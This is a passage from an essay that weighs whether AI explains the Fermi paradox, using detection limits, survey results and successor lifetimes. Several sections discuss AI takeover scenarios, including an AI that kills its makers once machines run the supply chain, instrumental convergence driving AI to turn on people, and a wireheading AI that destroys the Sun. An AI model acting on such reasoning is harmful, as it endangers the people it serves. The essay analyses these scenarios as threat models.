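|---|---|---|
| AI kills it and spreads | 40% | 36% |
| Something else destroys it and nothing spreads | 10% | 18% |
| It survives and spreads | 50% | 45% |

AI's share of the disasters falls from four-fifths to two-thirds, mostly because the other disasters have become more likely, while the chance that AI kills us has hardly changed. Lewis himself allows that intelligent life might have one chance in a googol ($10^{100}$) of arising on a given planet and then one chance in ten of surviving AI. In that case we would see no other civilisations, and AI would still be the main danger to us.

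### One civilisation in a million

Garrett's figures show how few successors a silent Galaxy allows. His birth rate $B$ is 0.01 civilisations a year. If successors last 100 million years, a million civilisations arise during one successor's lifetime. The expected number of detectable successors is $B\,s\,d\,L_m$, and keeping it below one requires

$$s\,d < \frac{1}{B L_m} = \frac{1}{0.01 \times 10^8} = 10^{-6}.$$

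If machine successors are always detectable, fewer than one civilisation in a million may leave a machine successor. This limit depends on how long the machines last and how often civilisations arise, so the last column of the table uses a much lower birth rate for civilisations. That rate is found by cutting Garrett's factor for life, intelligence and technology from one in ten to one in a million.

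| Successor's lifetime | Limit on $s \times d$ if $B$ is 1 per 100 years | Limit if $B$ is 1 per 10 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 1 in 10,000 | none |
| 10 million years | 1 in 100,000 | none |
| 100 million years | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

These boundaries are not sharp, since even with an expected number of three, there is a 5 per cent chance that the Galaxy has no successor today. More importantly, astronomers have not shown that the expected number is below one for machines that stay at home. If we could notice a stationary successor only within 300 light-years, or one part in 28,000 of the Galaxy's disc, then one civilisation in 36 could leave a successor that lasted 100 million years and we would still expect to see fewer than one. The one-in-a-million limit therefore applies to machines that are visible from across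 the Galaxy, or that spread until some are close to us.

For those machines, the limit also weakens the view that successors restore the count. If $B\,s\,d\,L_m$ is below one, then $s\,d\,L_m$ is below $1/B$, which is 100 years on Garrett's figures. Successors can then add at most a century of detectable life per civilisation, so they can make up for AI only if it shortens each civilisation's detectable life by less than a century on average. In the earlier example, which used the same birth rate, each civilisation lost 9,702 years to AI, and replacing them took about 97 successors at a time. That birth rate and a full recovery are therefore incompatible with a Galaxy that has no conspicuous machines. With one civilisation every ten million years, successors could add up to ten million years each without their expected number exceeding one. A recovery is then easy to reconcile with the silence,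 but the count to be restored is very small.

### AI that destroys its makers and itself

The visibility argument doesn't apply to an AI that dies along with its makers. Garrett's scenario of a war between AI-controlled arsenals is one example, because nothing that could expand survives. A reader of Lewis's post imagined another, in which an AI is told to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates their brains directly, works out how to blow up the Sun, and shuts down with its task complete.

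Such failures are possible, but they would have to happen almost every time. *The Great Filter isn't magic either* (2017) estimates that a late filter needs a failure rate of around 99.999 per cent, and a birth rate like Garrett's would require an even higher one.

The same post points out that evidence for a higher risk can make a danger a worse candidate for the Great Filter. Suppose people put the risk of nuclear war at 10 per cent, and a thorough new study raises it to 20. Nuclear war would then look more likely, but it would be a worse candidate, because a well-supported 20 per cent leaves less room for the true figure to be 99.99. Dangers that we understand badly make better candidates, and AI is certainly one of them. But even a convincing argument that AI has a 90 per cent chance of killing everybody would leave Garrett with ten million surviving civilisations to explain.

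Hanson's second objection to disasters that leave nothing behind, in *Two Types of Future Filters*, is that it is very hard to kill all life on a planet. Earth should stay habitable for another 1.5 billion years, and he doubts that any of the truly improbable steps towards intelligence happened in the last half billion. Even a disaster that wiped out most animals would therefore probably leave enough life for intelligence to evolve again. He concludes that such a disaster would be a delay rather than a filter.

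That is true only if each attempt has a reasonable chance. Suppose intelligence takes 100 million years to return, which gives a planet 15 more attempts. If self-destructive AI ends nine attempts in ten, the chance that at least one survives is 79 per cent, and Hanson is right. If it ends 9,999 in 10,000, the chance is only 0.15 per cent. The repeated attempts weaken the filter by about a factor of 15, which is small for a filter that has to stop a hundred million civilisations. They therefore rule out moderately deadly versions of Garrett's war as filters, but not a version that is almost always fatal.

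### Machines that can't continue or don't leave

An AI might also outlive its makers by only a few weeks. It could be clever enough to design a virus that kills them and still depend on people to run the power stations and make its chips. Nothing would spread from such a planet, and a distant observer would see its radio signals stop. But a superintelligence that cared about its own future would presumably foresee the problem and wait until machines could run the whole supply chain. An AI that didn't wait would have to be reckless, mistaken or uninterested in survival. Some would be, but it is much harder to believe that practically all of them would be, on every planet, when the AIs that wait outlast the others.

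Machines that can sustain themselves at home may still be unable to travel between stars. One reader of Lewis's post suggests that the smallest industry able to maintain itself away from a living planet is too big to fit in a starship. Another, responding to the 2014 post, doubts that anything self-copying could survive the trip, and cites a model in which expansion can stall before it fills the Galaxy because colonies can reach only so far and each has a limited chance of founding more. A third reader objects that the chances wouldn't be independent from colony to colony, since a single civilisation that found a way to pass its goals on intact would keep expanding. This seems right for machines, which can copy their goals much more exactly than settlers can pass theirs on to their grandchildren.

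If interstellar travel is impossible, the Great Filter is the distance between stars, not AI, because civilisations would stay in their home systems whether or not AI killed them. AI could still lower the number of detectable civilisations in the Drake equation by ending radio transmissions early.

An AI might also be able to leave its planetary system but have no reason to. A reader of the 2014 post notes that many dangerous AIs would probably be weapons or failed attempts at safe AIs. Their makers would have given them goals confined to one planet, to keep them predictable or efficient. Perhaps most AIs therefore have no goals outside their own system.

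The usual answer appeals to instrumental convergence, since energy is useful for nearly everything and most of it is elsewhere. The same reader replies that energy from another star is irrelevant to an AI with a local goal, because it would arrive far too late. Another reader gives a better reason: such an AI may travel to make sure its task stays done. If it maximises the probability of that, and probes take few resources, it will send probes. The Sun-destroying AI, for example, might send one to the remains ten thousand years later to check that the star had blown up.

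Reasoning about goals in general can't settle this, because the answer depends on how people and aliens build AI. But the objection does expose a weakness in the takeover version of the filter. Bailey relied on instrumental convergence to explain why AI would turn on its makers on any planet, and the same thesis gives the AI a reason to keep gathering resources after its makers are dead. A defender of the filter can consistently say that an AI would want a whole planet and no more, because the rest is too far away to be worth the wait, but must then explain why this is true of all but about one AI in a hundred million. That is much harder than explaining why it might be true of most.

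A ruler might also forbid expansion. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson considers a world government that stops anyone from leaving because it fears that colonists would grow more powerful than itself. He doesn't mention AI, but a machine successor could fill that role and would not risk having the next generation lift the ban. Hanson finds it hard to imagine such a ban lasting as long as the civilisation does. *Re: The Great Filter*, a message from a 1996 mailing-list debate, answers a similar proposal about very stable societies by pointing out that if even one civilisation in a thousand escapes, an enormous filter remains to be explained.

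A different reply is that machines might expand without being noticed. This drops the claim that AI is the filter and questions whether other civilisations are absent.

### Machines that arrive just behind their own light

The argument so far assumes that we would see expanding machines before they reached us. If they expanded at nearly the speed of light, we would have very little warning. *Once we can see them, it's too late*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, makes this point.

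Suppose that machines set out towards us from a distance $D$ at speed $v$. The light from their departure takes $D/c$ to get here, where $c$ is the speed of light, and the machines take $D/v$. We can see them coming for

$$\Delta t = D\left(\frac{1}{v} - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

| Speed | Warning from 100,000 light-years | Warning from a million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1c$ | 900,000 years | 9 million years |
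| $0.5c$ | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
| $0.9c$ | 11,000 years | 110,000 years |
| $0.99c$ | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| $0.999c$ | 100 years | 1,000 years |

The faster machines travel, the smaller the share of space in which we could see them before they arrive. Suppose machines set out at some past date from places whose light has since had time to reach us. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, machines travelling at speed $v$ would already have arrived from a fraction $(v/c)^3$ of that volume. We could see machines still on their way only in the rest, which is 87.5 per cent of the volume at half the speed of light but only 3 per cent at $0.99c$. We would probably not be here to observe the sky if such machines had already reached us, so an empty sky is strong evidence against slow expansion but rather weak evidence against fast expansion.

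Machines might not travel that fast. Going from $0.5c$ to $0.99c$ takes about 39 times as much energy per kilogram and only halves the journey time. Dust also becomes more dangerous, and the probe has to slow down at the other end, which readers of Lewis's post discussed for some time without finding a convincing solution. An AI racing a rival might still choose the higher speed, but one that believed it was alone might prefer to send more probes at half the speed, which should give us plenty of warning.

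Even at the highest speeds, the reply explains only why we don't see machines on the way, not why they haven't already arrived. One reader of Lewis's post argued that if AI soon follows radio and expands at almost the speed of light, every young civilisation will see an empty sky, however common life is. Another answered that expansion at that speed would use up the places where new civilisations could arise, so nearly all civilisations with empty skies would have appeared much earlier in cosmic history than we did. The first reader conceded that our late appearance was a problem.

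Suppose that only one civilisation in a million in our Galaxy produces expanding machines. With Garrett's birth rate, such a civilisation appears every 100 million years on average, and its machines cross the Galaxy in little more than 100,000 years at these speeds. Half of the civilisations that ever see an empty sky would then arise in roughly the first 70 million years after civilisations become possible. Dick thought that the first civilisation could have appeared in the Galaxy at least four billion years ago. If so, the chance that no expander has appeared since is $e^{-40}$, or about four in a billion billion.

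Dick's date may be too early. Readers of the 2014 post wondered whether a shortage of heavy elements or frequent supernovae kept the young Galaxy lifeless. If civilisations have been possible for only the last 500 million years, the chance of no expander rises, but only to 0.7 per cent. If instead one civilisation arises every ten million years, the expected number of expanders over four billion years is 0.0004, so their absence needs no explanation. Fast expansion can therefore explain why we don't see machines in distant galaxies, but their absence from our own still requires either very few civilisations or very few expanders.

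Humanity has, however, appeared early in the trillions of years for which small stars will shine. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Centauri Dreams, 2022) reviews a model by Hanson and colleagues that builds on this. In the model, "loud" aliens expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, leaving latecomers nowhere to evolve.

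## The view that machines last but are not seen, and what surveys can exclude

A machine successor might last for millions of years, and even spread between the stars, without doing anything astronomers on Earth would notice. It would add almost nothing to the number of observable civilisations, because $d$, the detectable fraction of its life, would be close to zero.

Such ideas are easy to propose but hard to test. They explain the silence only if the reason for staying quiet applies to nearly every machine, or if existing surveys would have missed the exceptions.

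### Garrett's detection window

Garrett moved towards this view a year after proposing that AI ends most civilisations. *Blink and you'll miss it* relies on the detection window, the time in which a civilisation's technology grows from the lowest level we can detect to the highest. He takes the highest level to be a million times the lowest, which is about twenty doublings, so the window lasts about twenty doubling times. In the table, $\alpha$ is the growth rate, and the last column uses his birth rate of one civilisation per century.

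| Doubling time | $\alpha$ per year | Detection window | Detectable civilisations in the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 0.03 | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 20 years | 0.2 |
| 8 months | 1 | 14 years | 0.14 |

The first two doubling times are Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge grew before 1900 and around 1950. Garrett thinks five years is reasonable for a society where AI has begun to speed up research, and a year or less for machines that improve themselves.

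The arithmetic is almost the same as in Garrett's 2024 paper, except that after 100 to 200 years civilisations become unrecognisable instead of dying. He calls this a "transcendence filter". The Galaxy again has one or two civilisations that we could detect, but it may contain far more that we couldn't. If every civilisation turned into machines that lasted a billion years, Garrett's birth rate would give ten million machine civilisations at a time, and we might recognise one of them. Radio silence fits extinction and transcendence equally well, so it can't be evidence for one over the other.

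Garrett points out that growth rates would vary and that searches would mostly find slow growers, which matters more than he suggests. Suppose nine civilisations in ten double their technology every year and the tenth doubles its technology every century. The average detectable window is then 218 years, about eleven times the typical one, and 92 per cent of detectable civilisations are slow growers. For AI to make the Galaxy look empty in this way, it has to speed up growth in nearly all civilisations.

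He also lists several ways a civilisation could stay visible for longer. It might leave a beacon that runs for thousands of years after its builders have moved on. AI might build better radio beacons instead of abandoning them, since a narrow signal remains an efficient way to attract attention. Very large structures could last for millions of years. The cost of replacing old equipment, a ban on some technologies or a natural disaster could slow growth. If one civilisation in ten left a beacon that ran for 10,000 years, the number we could detect would rise from 0.2 to about 10, even if everything else vanished within 20 years.

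The model is also vague about what a civilisation's technological level measures. A civilisation whose power use grows with its technology should become easier to see. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and 44 doublings would bring that to the Sun's entire output. The window can close for good only if technology keeps improving while power use, or at least visible power use, stays modest.

### Reasons for machines to be quiet

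De Visscher argues that machines would not waste resources on detectable emissions. That is a good reason for them not to leak radio waves, but the argument doesn't apply to heat. A machine that runs steadily on a watt of power has to give off a watt of heat, however efficiently it uses the power. Greater efficiency lets it do more with each watt, but doesn't give it a reason to use less power.

Power use might stop growing for other reasons. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) finds that world energy production grew by about 2 per cent a year from 1965 to 2024, although linear growth fits the data just as well. At 2 per cent a year, humanity's power use would match all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 450 years and the Sun's total output in about 1,500. Gurovich thinks waste heat would stop this growth long before then. Linear growth would take more than a million billion years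 to reach the Sun's output, so star-sized structures look unlikely either way. But sixty years of data from one species are a very poor guide to what machines would do. The waste-heat limit also applies to a planet that must stay cool for living things, and machines could put their industry in space.

As Sergey Ivliev explains in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Popov thinks that civilisations become too complicated for their makers to run, and so hand strategic decisions to AI that is too rational to expand for prestige. To explain why we see no machines, this would have to be true of nearly every AI. Even then, an AI that never left home could still be detectable if it ran a powerful transmitter or surrounded its star with solar collectors.

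Ivliev thinks rational machines would expand, but quietly. Let $p$ be the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys everything a civilisation has in one place, $V$ the value it puts on surviving, and $c$ the cost of keeping backups around other stars. Backups are worthwhile if

$$pV > c.$$

Sending probes to other stars could take very little power. Launching one ten-kilogram probe a year at 1 per cent of the speed of light takes an average of 1.4 megawatts, counting only the probe's kinetic energy. That is about one part in seven billion of the $10^{16}$ watts that Ivliev assumes a planet-wide civilisation can use. At that rate, it could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 planetary systems within 100 light-years in 10,000 years. If each probe built two or three more from local materials, their number could reach between a million and a billion within a few million years.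 Ivliev expects them to hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and keep away from living planets.

The inequality leaves out the danger that a backup becomes a rival and the danger that the probes copy themselves out of control. Carl Sagan and William Newman raised the second in 1983. Ivliev replies that a sensible AI would put strict limits on copying, but those limits would have to hold for millions of years in places nobody supervises.

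He thinks probes take so few resources to build and are so useful that any old civilisation with a self-sustaining machine industry in space would have sent some our way. Nobody has found any, so he infers that probably no such civilisation arose within reach of us, rather than that the Galaxy is full of quiet machines.

Ivliev replies to Popov that what is rational depends on one's goals, so a small minority of civilisations that want backups is enough to fill a region with probes. The same argument counts against his prediction that expansion would be quiet. Whether a civilisation uses little power, limits copying and leaves living planets alone also depends on its goals, and a small minority without that restraint could fill the region with probes that are much easier to detect.

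### Colder places and later times

Computing gives machines another possible reason to be inconspicuous. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ costs at least

$$E = kT\ln 2,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. This is Landauer's limit. A machine that can dump its heat somewhere half as warm can therefore erase twice as many bits with the same energy.

In 2006 Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury used this to argue that machines devoted to computing would migrate towards the cold outer parts of the Galaxy, until a shortage of matter stopped them. If so, searches around nearby Sun-like stars may be in the wrong place. The machines wouldn't be invisible, though, because they would still give off heat, and the argument doesn't cover any that stayed behind.

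Machines could also wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations are aestivating, as animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly $3\times10^{-30}$ degrees, and a joule will then be enough to erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can today. A computer can avoid most of this energy use by working reversibly, without discarding information, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors and to create blank memory. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore save its energy and wait.

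The hypothesis assumes that some civilisations matured long before ours, spread over large volumes of space, act as a single agent and can defend what they hold. It also requires at least some of them to choose to sleep and to be almost invisible while they do.

This argument handles exceptions better than Popov's. Not every civilisation has to sleep, because one that expanded early could stop latecomers in its territory from doing anything conspicuous. Sandberg and colleagues predict that such a civilisation would also suppress natural processes that waste resources it wants later. Starlight seems to be one such waste, but a star turns less than 1 per cent of its mass into light, so the civilisation might tolerate the loss.

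Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is nothing to wait for. Erasing a bit moves its entropy, or disorder, somewhere else. The case for sleeping assumes that the entropy has to go into the background radiation, where the price depends on the temperature of the sky. But the universe is full of objects that are hotter or colder than one another. A machine can run an engine between a hot object and a cold one, use the engine to erase bits, and put the entropy into the cold object. It can continue until the two are equally warm. If the pair starts with entropy $S$ and ends with the maximum possible for its energy, $S_{\max}$, the number of bits it can erase is

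$$\frac{S_{\max}-S}{k\ln 2}.$$

The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in this expression, so the machine can perform as many erasures today as in a trillion years.

Waiting pays only after a civilisation has used up every such difference within reach. For that situation, Bennett and colleagues calculate that a store of matter at temperature $T_R$ under a sky at temperature $T$ can power a number of erasures proportional to

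$$\frac{T_R}{T}-1-\ln\frac{T_R}{T}.$$

With a store at 300 degrees above absolute zero, this is about 94 under a 3-degree sky and about 100,000 under a sky a thousand times colder, so waiting would bring roughly a thousandfold gain. Even so, the civilisation could first trap some of today's background radiation in a box and use it as another cold object, for as long as it could find matter to build boxes.

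So the cooling of the universe gives machines a reason to take control of as much matter as possible, which makes the silence harder to explain. The reply rests on a simplified model that ignores, for example, how thin the background radiation will become, and it acknowledges that a realistic cosmology might change the result. It also doesn't rule out machines sleeping for some other reason. But aestivation no longer follows from wanting as much computation as possible, and that inference was the hypothesis's main attraction.

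### What thermodynamics allows

If a machine can put its entropy into nearby matter, it may also be able to hide its heat there, but only on a small scale or for a short time. A planet like Jupiter could absorb the Sun's whole output for only about two years before warming by a thousand degrees. Machines that run on a star's light for millions of years have to radiate as much energy as they take in.

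They can choose the temperature at which they do it. A sphere of radius $R$ and surface temperature $T$ radiates

$$L = 4\pi R^2 \sigma T^4,$$

where $\sigma$ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. This gives the size of a structure that captures all of the Sun's light and the wavelength at which it glows most strongly. Such structures are called Dyson spheres, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, although a swarm of separate collectors would do the same job.

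| Temperature above absolute zero | Radius, in Earth-Sun distances | Strongest wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| 300 degrees | 1.7 | 10 micrometres |
| 100 degrees | 15 | 29 micrometres |
| 30 degrees | 170 | 97 micrometres |

Most recent searches used data from the infrared satellite WISE, which observed at wavelengths up to about 22 micrometres. They could therefore miss a structure at 30 kelvin, although the star inside would disappear from visible light. But a structure that cold needs 10,000 times the area of one at 300 kelvin, and would weigh more than Earth even at one gram per square metre.

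Whether machines would run cold depends on whether they are short of energy, material or time. A joule allows ten times as many bit erasures at 30 kelvin as at 300, so machines with limited energy should prefer the cold. But each square metre of radiator sheds only a ten-thousandth as much heat at 30 kelvin, and so supports only a thousandth as many erasures per second. Machines that were short of material, or needed to compute quickly, would run warm and be fairly easy to see.

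Thermodynamics makes it much easier for machines to stay hidden if they don't use a star's worth of power. At Landauer's limit and 30 kelvin, $10^{30}$ erasures a second take about 290 megawatts, the output of a modest power station. If a human brain performs very roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, that is enough for a million billion brains. The waste heat would be too faint to detect from another star. A vast machine society could therefore go unseen without breaking any physical law, provided that its technology came close to the limit and none of its members used the spare starlight for something else.

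### Galaxy-wide machines

Astronomers can rule out the most conspicuous machines fairly well. Machines that collect starlight give off its energy again as infrared, so a galaxy whose machines used most of its starlight would be dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. The Ĝ survey looked for this in WISE data on about 100,000 galaxies. In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues reported that it had found no galaxy in which machines turn more than 85 per cent of the starlight into heat. This implies, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about three galaxies in 100,000 are like this.

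That result is stronger than it may sound, because a galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and any one of them could have produced the civilisation that took over the rest. The survey therefore covers roughly $10^{16}$ stars, and finds that none of them gave rise to machines that used nearly all of their galaxy's light early enough for us to see it.

Machines that used a tenth of the starlight in every galaxy would have gone unnoticed, because ordinary dust also absorbs light and re-emits it as infrared. As Ivliev says, the null result is evidence against empires that use a great deal of energy, but not against quiet expansion. It also weakens the view that machines commonly spread and seek all the energy they can get.

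### Machines around a single star

The largest recent search for partial Dyson spheres is Project Hephaistos, which examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. In 2024 it reported seven candidates, all small red stars that, unlike ordinary ones, seemed to give off between 7 and 17 per cent of their energy as infrared.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star. WISE could not separate the stars from the galaxies, so it had measured their combined light. At 15 micrometres, the two stars contribute only about 2 and 10 per cent of that light. A Dyson sphere would be so small that Webb would see it and its star as a single point.

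The other five have not been examined in the same way, but background galaxies probably explain them too. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) tests whether the infrared comes from the star's exact position, and Zackrisson and colleagues report that for most of the seven it doesn't. The method isn't decisive, since it missed one of the two background galaxies that Webb found.

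The project originally expected few such coincidences because it considered only the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at the longer wavelengths. But a background galaxy can be the reason WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. For all five million stars, the project's own figures imply about 60 coincidences instead of two or three, though other tests would have removed many of them.

Some of the five million stars could still have large collectors around them. Dusty young stars look much like stars with collectors, and the search discarded objects that might be young. Zackrisson and colleagues describe the project's earlier limits as relatively weak except for nearly complete spheres. A structure that captured 1 per cent of its star's light would probably have gone unnoticed.

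The sample is also small compared with the Galaxy. If the Galaxy has 200 billion stars, the search covered one in 40,000 of them. Even if it would have recognised every Dyson sphere in its sample, finding none would rule out only there being more than about 120,000 in the whole Galaxy. In the earlier example where machine successors restored the count, 97 of them existed at a time. If each had built a Dyson sphere, the odds would still be about 400 to one against the sample containing any.

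Radio searches have a similar problem. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) describes observations of 70,857 stars with the Green Bank Telescope. The search looked for signals only a few hertz wide, which nothing in nature produces. It detected more than 100 million, all from human technology.

To turn this into a limit, let $n$ be the number of stars observed, $\eta$ the chance that the software notices a detectable signal, and $D$ the share of the time that a transmitter is pointing at us. With no detections, the fraction of stars that have such a transmitter is, at 95 per cent confidence, below

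$$f = \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{\eta D} \approx \frac{3}{n\,\eta D}.$$

Margot finds that at most about one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light-years has a transmitter that always points at us and appears at least as strong as one sending out $5\times10^{16}$ watts in all directions. That is about 2,300 times the strength of the old Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico. If the transmitters pointed our way only 1 per cent of the time, the limit would be a hundred times weaker, at about one star in 160.

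The share of signals a survey detects depends heavily on its software. Margot inserted 10,000 artificial signals into the data and recovered 94 per cent of them. In a simulation, another widely used method recovered between 6 and 25 per cent of signals whose frequency drifted at 2 to 9 hertz per second, as a signal from a spinning planet might.

*Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) gets a tighter limit from a survey by Breakthrough Listen, a large privately funded search. A radio telescope pointed at one star also picks up signals from the stars behind it, and the paper estimates that 1,229 pointings covered about 6.2 million stellar objects. Within about 8,000 light-years, at most one system in 100,000 has a transmitter as powerful as those in Margot's limit. This applies only to transmitters that are almost always on and whose signals hardly drift, which is a serious restriction because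 some software handles drift badly.

None of this would reveal weak broadband leakage like Earth's. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, therefore looked for excess broadband radio emission from stars within about 330 light-years, using images that the Very Large Array in New Mexico took between 2017 and 2026. In the first set of images, 51 radio sources lined up closely with a star. Fifty were stars that naturally emit radio waves, and the last was probably a background object. Croft found no convincing candidate in the later images either.

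The search would have missed Earth even at the distance of the nearest star. Croft calculates that our present leakage would be detectable only out to a quarter of a light-year, and the nearest star is more than four light-years away. Garrett's *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026) estimates that a civilisation using a thousand times as much power as we do would leak a thousand times as much. Such a civilisation's leakage would still be about 500 times too faint to detect at 200 light-years, and Barnard's Star, one of our closest neighbours, is the only individual star for which Croft can exclude it. The estimate is also a little awkward for the detection window, because in this paper Garrett expects a civilisation's broadband leakage to increase as it advances.

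Surveys can rule out some deliberate signals. Ben Zuckerman has suggested that a nearby civilisation wanting contact would aim a strong, continuous beam at promising planets, perhaps with a 60-megawatt transmitter. Croft's search would have detected such a beam from any of the 208,232 stars with usable measurements if the power were spread over the frequencies searched, but it found none. However, Zuckerman proposed a much narrower signal at a higher frequency, which this search can't rule out.

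The next table compares the three radio limits. The last column gives the number of transmitters each limit would still allow in the Galaxy if the same fraction applied to all 200 billion stars.

| Search | Signal | Least power, if sent in all directions | Upper limit | Transmitters still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margot | Narrow | $5\times10^{16}$ watts | 1 star in 16,000 | 13 million |
| *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* | Narrow, almost no drift | $5\times10^{16}$ watts | 1 system in 100,000 | 2 million |
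| Croft | Broadband | $2\times10^{19}$ watts | 1 star in 43,000 | 5 million |

Garrett remarks that if long-lived beacons existed, we might expect to have detected one by now. That seems much too optimistic, because surveys still allow for millions of them. At the birth rate he uses for civilisations, only 10,000 beacons would exist at any one time if every civilisation left one that lasted a million years.

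Counting stars also overstates how thorough the searches have been, because a signal could be at another frequency, come at another time or be too weak to detect. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar combined eight such properties and estimated that large radio searches had covered about $6\times10^{-18}$ of the possibilities. They compared this to a hot tub's worth of water out of all the oceans. The figure depends on the range chosen for each property, and many of the possibilities may be signals that nobody would ever send. But even if later searches had covered a thousand times as much, almost all the possibilities would remain unexplored.

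### Small probes

None of these surveys could find the machines that Ivliev describes. If a billion of his probes were scattered through the Galaxy and each used a kilowatt, together they would use a trillion watts, a twentieth of what humanity uses. No telescope could pick out that heat against billions of stars, so probes like these would add nothing to the number of observable civilisations unless one were very close.

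The Solar System is therefore the place to look. Ivliev suggests the Moon, the asteroids and orbits where a small object could stay for a very long time, and mentions a proposal to search images of the lunar surface for artefacts. He admits that such searches remain underdeveloped.

This weakens his inference that no old civilisation with a machine industry in space arose within reach of us. Not having found a probe is good evidence against probes only if we would probably have found one. If an inactive probe in the asteroid belt had a one in a hundred chance of being noticed by now, our failure to notice one would lower the odds that it is there by only 1 per cent.

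## How long artificial agents could last

Machine successors can make up for the civilisations that AI ends only if they last far longer than their makers would have. De Visscher gave them a median lifetime of a million years, and Dick and Rees expect billions, but none of the three worked out what could go wrong in that time. There are no machines of that age to learn from. The two Voyager spacecraft have run for nearly 50 years, about one two-millionth of the 100 million years assumed in some of the earlier examples.

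### What has to survive

A machine's "lifetime" can mean several things. A device, such as a chip or a probe, is a single physical object that wears out. A program can outlive its device, because anyone with a copy can run it on a new one. Goals can outlive a program if its replacement pursues them too. A machine society is a group of artificial agents that keep one another supplied with power and parts. It can outlast all its original devices, programs and goals, much as a country can outlast its citizens and laws.

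A detectable trace can outlast all of these. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* points out that the Voyager, Pioneer and New Horizons probes could still exist in millions or even billions of years, whether or not humanity does. They will have stopped working long before then.

The offset depends on how long the machine society lasts. The society has to keep replacing its devices, but no particular device has to last. Its goals can also change, as long as the new ones still involve staying in existence.

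### The hazard rate that a long life requires

Suppose a machine society has the same chance $h$ of ending every year. Its chance of surviving for $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$, and its mean lifetime is the area under that curve:

$$\bar{L} = \int_0^\infty e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{1}{h}.$$

A mean of 100 million years therefore needs a hazard rate of $10^{-8}$ a year, or one chance in a million per century.

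Observation can't establish a rate that low. At a hazard rate of $3/t$ per year, a machine has about a 5 per cent chance of running for $t$ years without a fatal failure. Fifty years without one therefore rules out only rates above 6 per cent a year, which means the mean lifetime is probably more than 17 years. Showing a rate of $10^{-8}$ per year in this way would take 300 million years of operation without a fatal failure, summed over all the similar machines observed.

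The silence of the sky might give a limit from the other direction. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, assume that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like habitable planets, that each produces one technological civilisation, and that a planet stays habitable for five billion years. The number of civilisations present is then

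$$N = 10^6 \times \frac{L}{5\times10^9} = \frac{L}{5{,}000}.$$

If we are alone, $N$ is at most one and $L$ is at most about 5,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction. It is also a bound on the average lifetime, so one civilisation in 20,000 could leave a successor that lasted 100 million years without adding more than 5,000 years to that average. More seriously, the surveys described above can't distinguish a Galaxy with one civilisation from a Galaxy with ten. Rahvar and Rouhani accept that civilisations lasting up to about 100,000 years could coexist without ever noticing one another.

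The hazard rate may also change with age. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* models this with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of components:

$$h(t) = \frac{k}{t_s}\left(\frac{t}{t_s}\right)^{k-1}, \qquad S(t) = e^{-(t/t_s)^k}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of surviving for $t$ years, $t_s$ sets the timescale, and $k$ determines whether the danger grows or shrinks over time. In the table, $t_s$ is 1,000 years.

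| $k$ | Hazard rate | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises with age | Practically none | Practically none |
| 1 | Constant | 1 in 22,000 | Practically none |
| 0.2 | Falls with age | 1 in 5 | 1 in 54 |

How long artificial successors last therefore depends almost entirely on whether they become safer as they age. They might, since they can learn from accidents and spread to more places. But a low hazard rate among old successors wouldn't show this, because a group's average rate can fall even if no member gets safer. If half of all successors face a 1 per cent chance of ending each year and the other half a 0.001 per cent chance, then after a thousand years almost all of the fragile half will have gone. The average rate will have dropped from 0.5 per cent to about 0.001 per cent, although each survivor's own risk is unchanged.

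### Redundancy and shared causes of failure

The obvious way to get a very low hazard rate is to keep spares. Suppose a successor has five sites, any of which could rebuild the others, and each site has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given century. If the failures are independent, all five fail in the same century with a chance of

$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10}.$$

If the surviving sites always rebuild the lost ones before the next century, the mean lifetime is ten billion centuries, or a trillion years.

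The rebuilding is essential, because without it the last of the five sites would fail after about 23,000 years on average, only 2.3 times as long as a single site.

If one cause could also destroy all five sites together, with a chance of one in a million per century, the total hazard per century would be $10^{-6} + 10^{-10}$, and the mean lifetime would fall from a trillion years to just under 100 million. More sites would barely help, because with this shared risk four sites already give a mean of 99 million years, and a thousand would add less than another million.

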